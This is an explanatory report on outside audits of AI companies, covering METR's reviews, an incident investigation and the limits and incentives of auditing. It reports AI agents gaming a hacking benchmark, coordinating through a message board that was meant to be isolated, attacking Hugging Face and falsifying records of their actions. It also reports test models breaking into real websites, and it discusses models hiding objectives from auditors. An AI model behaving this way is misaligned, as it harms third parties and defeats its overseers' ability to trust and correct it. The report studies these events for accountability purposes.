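METR and other outside assessors reviewed OpenAI's method for estimating how dangerous a malicious user could make gpt-oss-120b by retraining it. METR received a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial on another model, o4-mini. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess gpt-oss-120b's overall abilities or judge whether OpenAI should release its weights.

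METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. One recommendation was to run extra checks on ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can spot errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o3 model had already beaten experts on the other three biology tests, so ProtocolQA seemed especially likely to decide whether OpenAI classified a model as dangerous. An earlier version had overstated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one.

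METR could not find out what OpenAI's danger threshold was. OpenAI first told METR that it made a holistic judgment, and later that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks. It did not share these thresholds or explain how it had chosen them. METR could help OpenAI measure the danger better, but without the thresholds it couldn't tell readers which result would have counted as too dangerous. An auditor of M would have the same problem if M's developer kept its threshold secret.

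### Four companies' internal agents

In February and March 2026, METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how staff used them. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment," in which agents run on their own without any human knowing.

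The companies had no right to approve METR's public report, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But the report states that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability." METR published it on May 19, seven weeks before agents at OpenAI began organizing without their developers' knowledge.

### The Hugging Face investigation

On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which each agent must use a particular security flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden code. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave one another messages in a shared system for installing software, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company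 that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) answers seven questions agreed with OpenAI, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behavior, whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

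The investigators initially had two days at OpenAI's offices, later extended to six days over three visits. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth and could request data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

The extra time changed the investigators' understanding of the evidence. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then learned that "PHASEONE", which they had thought was a stage in one of the agents' projects, was part of the name of an agent that had coordinated hundreds of others.

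Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym would score them. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents found a way to generate the hidden codes. But they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the codes, so they didn't simply submit them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

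The evidence was open to tampering. Agents had falsified part of the record of their actions in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, although every case the investigators found was small and easy to spot. OpenAI also said agents had gained administrator access to the system behind the message board by July 19, a day before the company copied the messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, but couldn't rule it out.

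The three investigators also had far more material than they could read, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They had AI agents do much of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself taken part in the incident. It made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they doubted they would have noticed if it had.

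OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes that report as an account of how the agents carried out the hack. The outside investigators focused on why the agents did it and how they worked together. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI drew on their findings when writing it, so agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent investigations would be. The outside investigation excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, so readers have to rely on OpenAI for information about it.

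By the time both reports came out, OpenAI had slowed development of frontier models while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The outside investigation provides no assurance that the new safeguards work. METR has argued that a full investigation should also trace misbehavior to its causes in training and assess the planned fixes, which The Decoder reports could take weeks or months.

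### Accidents during outside tests

The Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own test environment, but outside testers have had accidents too. In August, OpenAI (2026) described two of these accidents.

The first happened at the UK AI Security Institute, during the hacking tests in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It had told them which systems were off limits but hadn't explicitly said how they could use the internet. It identified 19 unsanctioned events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. The tests began on July 25, and the institute noticed the problem on July 28 and contained it within about an hour.

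The second happened at the security firm Irregular, which had meant to run its test offline and had told the models they had no internet access. A configuration error gave them access, and the test's fictional target had the same name as a real website. A model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular paused the tests. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular's audit was still under way and had found no effects beyond the site's own data. Models from other developers were involved in related incidents in the same environment.

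An auditor testing for hacking ability has good reason to switch off a model's safeguards, as the institute did. This puts the most dangerous version of the model on computers that its developer doesn't control. If several auditors test M like this, each has to be able to contain it, so auditors need skill in security as well as evaluation. OpenAI said it would review how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards for outside tests, and how testers monitor and stop the tests. Irregular planned to publish guidance on containment.

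### The speed of Anthropic's research

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to data on training and compute, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but considered that figure very uncertain.

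METR gave little weight to the most dramatic evidence, informal polls in which Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. It pointed out that the employees had put little effort into their answers, and that a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

This review also shows why access to undeclared or unreleased models matters. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 on Anthropic's benchmark index and explained that the difference came from including newer models that the company hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three models that had finished training since July, which METR knew only by codenames that Anthropic supplied.

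Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

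The findings may matter under Anthropic's safety policy, which has special rules for models that dramatically accelerate AI research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who took her colleagues' report to show that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, along with new safety measures.

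### How far the reviews went

METR doesn't grade its reviews by AI Assurance Level, so the levels below are rough comparisons.

| Review | What it covered | Closest level | Computing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports | Models and their safeguards; a little governance | AAL-1 | An effective-compute estimate that METR couldn't verify |
| gpt-oss | One method of testing a model | Narrower than AAL-1 | None |
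| Four-company pilot | Internal models, their use and monitoring | AAL-1 | No inspection reported |
| Hugging Face | The behavior of agents in one incident | Some evidence typical of AAL-2, but only six days | None |
| Anthropic's research speed | Model progress and research practices | Partly AAL-2 | Company data on compute; no inspection reported |

The study of Anthropic's research speed came closest to examining hardware use. METR used compute data to rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. An auditor looking for a hidden training run would also have to confirm that the data were complete.

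Governance received even less attention. METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had reported a violation related to the 2025 sabotage report, and the company said it had received no such reports about sabotage risks. But none of these reviews tried to establish whether the right people, with the right information, had approved a release, so they offer no precedent for an auditor checking the claim that M's safety committee approved its release.

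### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access like that of employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Anthropic's McCandlish said METR's study had begun well before the pledge and was separate from it. In his statement, he did not name any embedded evaluators or say when they would arrive.

In its November agreements, OpenAI promised the four assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The table shows the work planned for this first phase, based on the announcements that Mowshowitz quotes.

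| Assessor | Task | Planned access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and flagged behavior |
| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its tests missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
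| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Examine models' internals to monitor training and fix problems | Internal models and systems, through its own software |

The three organizations have different publication terms. Apollo Research plans two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce can't tell the public about its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's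 own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role looks more like contract work.

Some of the announced work is not yet settled. METR had recently completed a stress test of OpenAI's monitoring, but the two had not yet agreed on the scope of a broader test. Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with about eight more weeks with broader access in early 2027.

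Critics quickly compared the agreements with Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for technical, security or commercial reasons, and chooses which employees Apollo Research can speak to. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

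If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under such terms, the tester who asked for a larger budget for M's hacking test couldn't discuss the refusal with an assessor in confidence. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

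OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration. He doesn't claim to know whether the firings were justified, but he thinks they could also discourage other staff from speaking to assessors. All three regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

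The agreements would still give outsiders a closer look at training and internal use than most earlier reviews did. But none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which Mowshowitz considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

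## Which claims an outside audit cannot settle

Wider access would let outside assessors check more of what an AI company says about itself, but some claims would remain unsettled even if the company handed over every file, because no file could prove them. How far an audit can settle a claim depends on what would make the claim true.

### Seven kinds of claim

For each kind of claim, the table gives a typical sentence, the best evidence an auditor could get, and the strongest conclusion the auditor could honestly sign.

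| What is claimed | Typical sentence | Best available evidence | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something exists | "We have a rule for halting a release." | The document, with its date and earlier versions | The rule was in force on March 6, in the form we read |
| Someone did something | "Our safety committee approved the release." | Records from the time, held in separate systems; separate interviews | The committee voted on March 6, before the release |
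| A measurement gave a certain result | "M solved 45 percent of the exercises." | Raw outputs; a rerun of a random sample | The score is right, within a stated margin, for this version and setup |
| Nothing is missing | "We have no more dangerous model." | Compute records, interviews, whistleblowers, inspections | We found no sign of undeclared training above a stated size at the sites we examined |
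| Something won't happen | "Criminals won't be able to use M for break-ins." | Tests under stated conditions; experience with similar systems | On these assumptions, the risk over the next three months appears low |
| A safeguard is good enough | "Our safeguards are adequate." | Attacks by skilled testers; a standard set in advance | The safeguards met that standard against attackers with this much skill, time and money |
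| An intention is sincere | "We will withdraw M if it proves dangerous." | Past conduct; private messages; who has the power to act | Named people can withdraw M, and we found nothing that contradicts the promise |

An auditor with good access can usually settle claims about documents, past actions and measurements, because these leave traces. Claims that nothing is missing are much easier to disprove than to prove. For example, an auditor can disprove a company's claim that it has declared all its models by finding one it left out, but some doubt will remain however many searches find nothing. The other claims that an audit can't settle depend on future events, a standard that somebody has to choose, or people's private intentions.

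In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) distinguish descriptive claims, which report a result, from normative claims that a model is safe enough or that its safeguards are adequate. Developers tend to publish less evidence for normative claims, even though these claims justify a release. A company may describe a general knowledge test well enough for outsiders to repeat it, but summarize its biological weapons testing in a paragraph that leaves out the method and the reason for the threshold.

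They propose limiting each claim to what is supported by evidence that someone else can review. The proposal is for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but it would suit release statements too. If M's developer refused to show its hacking exercises to anyone, even in confidence, it could still say that M failed ten simulated break-ins, but it could not use that result to tell the public that M is below the danger threshold.

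### Claims too vague to check

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers, recommends asking what exactly a company claims, what it tested, and whether the test supports the claim. If M's developer had written only that "M has undergone rigorous testing and is safe for general use," an auditor could not answer any of these questions from that statement.

A vague claim is also almost impossible to refute. If the auditor found that M had completed two of ten break-ins, the developer could reply that the testing was still rigorous and that two successes don't make M unsafe for *general* use. If the claim didn't specify a version or a test, the developer could also say that the result came from another checkpoint or that it had meant a different test. Vague claims are therefore less risky for a company than precise ones, unless readers learn to discount them.

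*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) examined whether an outsider could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 makers of AI models, using only the information published with each claim. Chaudhury scored the claims on his own six-field rubric, which covers what someone would need to reproduce a claim. Only 21 percent, or about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The rest failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the test was not fully described, or outsiders had no access to the setting in which the company ran it.

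Chaudhury calls the study a proof of concept, and the figure is rough. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from 13 to 33 percent. Another researcher using a different rubric might also score the claims differently. Above all, the study measures whether the public can check a claim, not whether the claim is true. An auditor with inside access could fill in a missing test description or visit the test environment, so an audit should be able to verify a larger share. Access helps less with ambiguous wording, because the auditor would first have to get the company to say what it meant.

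A larger study, *From Claims to Compliance* (Mahule, 2026), also found that most claims lacked solid support. It rated 412 claims from Hugging Face model cards and from reports by HELM, a public benchmarking project, on a three-point scale. About 38 percent were well supported and 20 percent had no support. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26 percent well supported and 28 percent unsupported. The two studies used different documents and scales, so the difference between 21 and 38 percent is little evidence of which companies or documents are better.

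A company can also score poorly on disclosure despite having good practices. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on promises they made to the US government, using only what they had disclosed. The average was 52 percent overall but 17 percent for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may guard their weights well without saying so. Public documents can't show whether they do, but an auditor could find out.

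Vagueness is the easiest of these problems to fix, because M's developer could remove most of it by adding the checkpoint, token budget and threshold to its statement. Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund watchdogs that rate whether companies' claims and auditors' reports are detailed enough for someone with similar access to reproduce them.

An auditor may be unable to verify even a precise claim. Checking that "M's training data contained no stolen medical records", for example, would mean searching trillions of tokens and confirming that the company had provided all of them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) advises lawmakers not to require disclosures that nobody can verify unless they also create the means to verify them.

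### What the company hasn't shown

An auditor can compare every document a company provides, find them all consistent, and still not know about one the company withheld. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem. The problem is hard to solve partly because small actions can have large effects. An employee can switch off a safety feature in seconds or carry a model's weights out of a data center on a USB stick.

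The release statement implies a claim of this kind, that the company has no more dangerous model elsewhere. The auditor first has to define "more dangerous", since another model might be worse than M at hacking but better at biology. Suppose the auditor settles on this version: "Between October 1 and March 9, the company had no model that did better than M on the simulated break-in."

According to Baker and colleagues, an auditor checking a claim like this has to confirm that the company described its declared computing accurately, and also look for computing it didn't declare. For M's developer, the auditor would run the break-in on every model on the company's list, account for the use of its known data centers, and search for hidden ones.

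Auditors can use compute records to estimate how large an undeclared training run could be, since it has to fit within the compute that declared work left unused. But records that start in October wouldn't reveal a model the company trained in August, or weights it obtained from someone else. The records also don't show what a model can do. If they show an unexplained six-week job, the auditor knows to ask about it but can't tell from the records whether the result was dangerous.

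From interviews, an auditor can learn what a job was for and hear about models that never appeared on the list. Someone who wants to hide a model also has to get several people to tell the same story. The chance of finding a hidden model through interviews depends on how many people know about it. If 40 of a company's 400 researchers know and the auditor interviews 20 researchers at random, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of them knows. If only four know, the chance is 19 percent, and an interviewee who knows still has to tell the truth.

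A whistleblower program lets anyone who knows about a problem come forward, even months after the audit, so the auditor doesn't have to pick the right person to interview. The rewards Brundage and colleagues propose would give whistleblowers a reason to take the risk.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers interviews and whistleblower programs likely to be effective for a wide range of claims. Baker and colleagues are less sure, and have doubts about how well these methods work on small, loyal groups. Those doubts seem justified for a company audit, where a handful of people might be enough to hide something.

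A calculation with invented numbers shows what each method adds. Suppose a skeptical reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the company secretly trained a large new model and, separately, a 10 percent chance that it secretly gave M a little extra training in hacking. Assume that compute records would catch 80 percent of large hidden runs and 5 percent of small ones, interviews 60 and 10 percent, and whistleblowers 50 and 10 percent. The table shows how the reader's suspicion should fall as each method finds nothing.

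| Stage | Large hidden model | Small extra training of M |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 10% | 10% |
| Compute records show nothing | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| Interviews also reveal nothing | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| No whistleblower comes forward | 0.4% | 7.9% |

With these numbers, the audit almost eliminates the suspicion of a large hidden model but barely reduces the other suspicion. Both kinds of deception could be serious, since extra training in hacking might take M past the danger threshold.

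The calculation also assumes that the methods fail independently. Baker and colleagues describe their verification methods as largely independent, which is reasonable for a chip log and a whistleblower hotline. But a manager who keeps a secret project small to stay out of the compute records also reduces the number of people who could talk about it, so the project is likely to escape all three methods.

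An auditor who had used all three could sign a statement such as "None of the models we were shown did better than M on the break-in, and we found no sign of undeclared training above 10^25 FLOP at the company's known sites." This is useful to a customer or regulator, but narrower than what many readers would infer from the release statement.

### What the model hasn't shown

The completeness problem also arises inside a model. An auditor may want to know that M has no hidden objective, such as inserting security flaws into the code it writes for certain customers. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests of a model's behavior can't establish this. If M conceals the objective during tests, its results look the same as those of a model without one.

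They call assurance fragile if an independent party can't repeat the check, or if that kind of evidence couldn't support the claim. The claim may still be true. They accept that behavioral tests are enough to show that a model has an ability or to measure its bias, and object only to using them to show that a model lacks a property it could hide.

They also want auditors to look inside the model, for example with probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's activations. They cite a study in which probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Even that accuracy wouldn't settle whether M is ever deceptive. If M gave a million responses and 100 were deceptive, the probe would flag nearly all of those along with about 10,000 honest ones. An auditor would have to investigate all these false alarms and still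 wouldn't know whether the probe misses kinds of deception absent from its training.

Seth and Sankarapu themselves say that methods for examining a model's internals are not yet mature enough to close the gap. The tools tested in AuditBench had uneven results, which supports that caution. For now, an auditor can report that M showed no hidden objective under specified tests of its behavior and internals, but can't certify that M has none.

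### Forecasts, acceptable risk and sincerity

In practice, an auditor can't prove that M will never help a criminal. Formal verification can prove mathematically that a program won't respond in certain ways to certain inputs, and Reuel and colleagues note that researchers have used it to study neural networks that help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. But the calculations quickly become too complex for models of M's size. It would also be hard to specify what to prove, since nobody has a mathematical definition of "helps a criminal."

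An auditor therefore has to forecast from tests and experience. The earlier calculation from failed attempts gives an upper limit on M's failure rate, but only if future requests resemble the auditor's. The auditor has to judge whether they will, which depends on criminals, customers and future tools. The auditor can explain that judgment and say what would change it, but can't verify it as they could verify the date of a vote from a log.

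Even a perfect forecast would not settle whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose everyone agrees that there is a 1 percent chance each year that criminals will use M in an attack that costs $1 billion. The expected loss is $10 million a year. The developer might accept that risk because M earns far more. A hospital might not, because it receives none of M's profits and an attack could shut down its emergency department. They agree on the facts but disagree about who should bear the risk and how much weight to give a rare disaster.

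The auditor can check that the developer made the estimate honestly and that the right people accepted the risk. If a law or an industry standard sets a maximum, the auditor can also check whether the estimate exceeds it. But whoever set that maximum has then decided what risk is acceptable, and following a rule doesn't show that the rule is good enough.

Promises are also hard to verify. Suppose the developer says it will withdraw M if M proves dangerous. The auditor can find out whether anyone has the authority to do so, whether the company has withdrawn a model before, and whether its leaders say the same thing in private. An email in which the chief executive assures investors that the company would never withdraw M would be strong evidence that the developer would break its promise, but finding no such email is only weak evidence that it would keep it.

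A company may break even a promise it made sincerely. Anthropic may have fully meant its original commitment to pause when it made it, but it dropped the commitment in 2026. Readers would therefore learn less from an audit of a company's sincerity than from an auditor's report on what the company would lose by breaking its promise and who could stop it from doing so.

### What readers think an audit promises

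Accountants use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what auditors can verify and what readers of company accounts expect of them. A familiar example is the belief that a clean audit guarantees there was no fraud.

The gap could easily be wider for AI. Suppose an auditor tests M for three weeks and reports that it found no evidence that M can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The developer then writes "independently audited for safety" on its sales page. A hospital that reads only that page may think that M is safe in every respect, that the developer is honest, and that both will still be true next year, none of which the auditor claimed.

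To reach readers who never open the report, the auditor could put the main limits in the same sentence as the conclusion and require the developer to quote that sentence in full. Longer lists of caveats won't help those readers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a company publishes a summary, the auditor should confirm that it is fair.

Lawmakers, too, can expect an audit to verify more than its access allows. Seth and Sankarapu compare the access that laws and official guidelines seem to assume with the access that outside evaluators usually get. In each of their seven main cases, the usual access was not enough to check at least one of the claims the rules covered. The laws and guidelines rarely specify what access a check requires, so this assessment depends partly on how Seth and Sankarapu interpret them.

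Better explanations can correct the idea that an audit guarantees what will happen in the future. But readers can reasonably expect an auditor to notice when someone has deleted a damning test, and if auditors can't do that, they need better methods.

### Can an audit rule out deception?

Brundage and colleagues think auditors could eventually meet that expectation. They describe AAL-4, their highest assurance level, as able to rule out "materially significant deception" by the company. At that level, auditors would quickly notice any violation of an assumption behind an important safety claim, before it led to significant harm. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-4 isn't feasible today and that even it would not give an absolute guarantee.

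The best argument that an audit could detect a large deception is that the deception would need resources that are hard to hide. A secret frontier model requires chips, electricity, money and skilled people, and an auditor has a separate chance to notice each. Baker and colleagues considered how rival states might cheat and outlined plausible ways around every practical obstacle to verification they identified, though much of the equipment they describe doesn't exist yet.

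The opposing view is that auditing methods will always lag behind the models. Krywko reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce told him that researchers don't really know how to deal with models that silently adapt to whoever seems to be asking. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. He also warned that an auditor who receives a million documents may get no further than one who receives none, and said that auditors mainly need access to people.

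Models may also become able to deceive auditors on their own initiative. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could carry out very sophisticated plans to undermine an audit. The minor falsifications by OpenAI's agents in July don't show that AI systems can do this yet, but auditors can no longer assume that the records an AI system produces are free of falsification.

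The two views conflict more over small deceptions than over large ones. An audit with complete compute records and many interviews could plausibly rule out a secret successor to M. It would have much more trouble ruling out an hour of extra training, a disabled filter or an objective hidden inside the model. Brundage and colleagues claim that AAL-4 could detect even relatively small hidden training runs, but this part of their proposal depends most on unfinished technology. At present, the evidence favors the view that audit methods are not yet adequate.

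Trials with planted deceptions could test both views. Brundage and colleagues want independent teams to attack the verification system by faking records, bypassing monitors and building hidden AI systems. The auditors would also have to examine honest companies, or honest periods at the same company, to measure how often they raise false alarms. If they caught all of 59 independent planted deceptions of one kind, they could say with 95 percent confidence that they miss fewer than about 5 percent of that kind. Hidden training runs and hidden objectives would need separate trials, and planting 59 large training runs would probably be too expensive to do at full scale.

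The trend in auditors' detection rate would matter as much as the rate in any one trial. If auditors kept catching the same share of deceptions as new models came out, the claim that audit methods always lag would look wrong. But last year's good result would be weak evidence about today's audits if the rate fell from 90 percent with one generation of models to 60 percent with the next. Researchers could also check whether earlier auditors had missed deceptions later revealed by leaks, lawsuits or former employees. These cases would be especially valuable because they could include tricks that the trial designers hadn't thought of.

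## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor

An auditor able to catch a deception may still have reasons to avoid looking for it or to describe it gently. AI companies currently choose nearly all of their outside reviewers and can decline to work with any of them again.

### How a fixed fee can still soften an audit

Suppose M's developer pays its auditor $1 million whatever the auditor concludes. The fixed fee rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but the developer can still influence the result in several ways.

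The developer can shop around before signing a contract. It might ask several firms how they would test M, then hire one that thinks 10 million tokens per attempt is enough. The developer may find such a firm even if all of them are honest. If five firms each have an independent 20 percent chance of accepting an inadequate test, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one of them will.

The developer also controls access, so it can answer a friendly auditor's questions the same day and make a difficult auditor wait two weeks for logs.

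The prospect of future work also gives the auditor a reason to go easy on the developer. If the developer has a 90 percent chance of renewing the contract each year, the auditor can expect nine more audits on average. If harsh findings cut that chance to 50 percent, the auditor can expect only one more. At a profit of $200,000 per audit, going easy is worth $1.6 million, even though the fee per audit stays the same. Finally, the developer may be able to ask for cuts to the report, or delay it until after M's launch.

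An unpaid evaluator is still not fully independent, because it needs access to the company's models and records. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that independence takes more than refusing payment. An auditor also has to worry about how an unfavorable report will affect its business.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these incentives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to have a yearly audit by a private firm, which the plant chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed this system for about half of 473 plants, selected at random, and kept it for the rest.

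In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent technical teams returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year of the two-year trial, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they audited reduced their pollution, and the worst polluters cut the most.

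The trial is strong evidence that the old arrangement corrupted audits and that a different one could correct much of the problem. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements.

The comparison with AI is also weaker where the auditor has to use judgment. Gujarat's auditors measured a physical quantity and compared it with a legal limit, so a second measurement could show that they had lied. Rerunning a test could similarly show that M's auditor had misreported a score. It would be much harder to show that the auditor had chosen an easy test to please the developer, because experts can honestly disagree about which test is right.

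### Enron, Wirecard and the 737 MAX

The US energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after using outside partnerships to hide debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, so Andersen risked losing both if it angered Enron. An AI evaluator that also sells advice or software to developers has the same conflict. Goodfire's work at OpenAI, part assessment and part debugging, raises this concern. The comparison fits METR less well, since METR doesn't sell its services to developers.

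Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Asian bank accounts probably didn't exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for years. The Financial Times reported that for more than three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about money Wirecard claimed to keep there, and had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. Carelessness may explain this just as well as EY's dependence on its client does. The case still closely resembles AI audits, in which the company being audited often selects the transcripts and supplies the list of models. Public supervision didn't help much. In 2019, Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned investors from increasing their bets against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against journalists who had reported on its accounts.

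Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning, but in that case the US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. A congressional committee later published a 2016 survey of the employees who did this work, in which 39 percent of respondents reported feeling undue pressure. Because Boeing employed them, the case is better evidence against self-certification than against outside audits. It's also relevant to evaluators who spend months inside an AI company, although they work for other organizations.

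People remember these three cases because they ended in disaster, so the cases show how checks can fail but not how often. Gujarat offers better evidence of how often checks fail, though from a very different industry.

### Who pays AI evaluators

Evaluators are much smaller than the companies they examine. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC. Its funding has grown from $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 to commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026. METR told CNBC that it took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, apart from free computing credits. METR could therefore lose a developer's goodwill without financial trouble, but it can't do this kind of work without access.

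Donations can also create conflicts of interest, for example if a donor owns shares in an AI company. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose all their financial relationships.

Anthropic pays for some of its outside evaluation. In September it announced that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside the company. It said it would fund them directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources." Paying evaluators directly is hard to reconcile with the independence Anthropic asks of them, which includes receiving no funding from the company, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Accenture is far too large to depend on this fee, but it has a commercial interest in Anthropic's reputation because it helps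 its own clients adopt Anthropic's models under a partnership announced in December 2025.

### Who decides what evaluators can publish

By October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The problem is hard to solve because the same detail, such as how a model is built, can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk.

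Anthropic now says it can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. But Anthropic gives these terms only to evaluators in the top two of its three access tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports.

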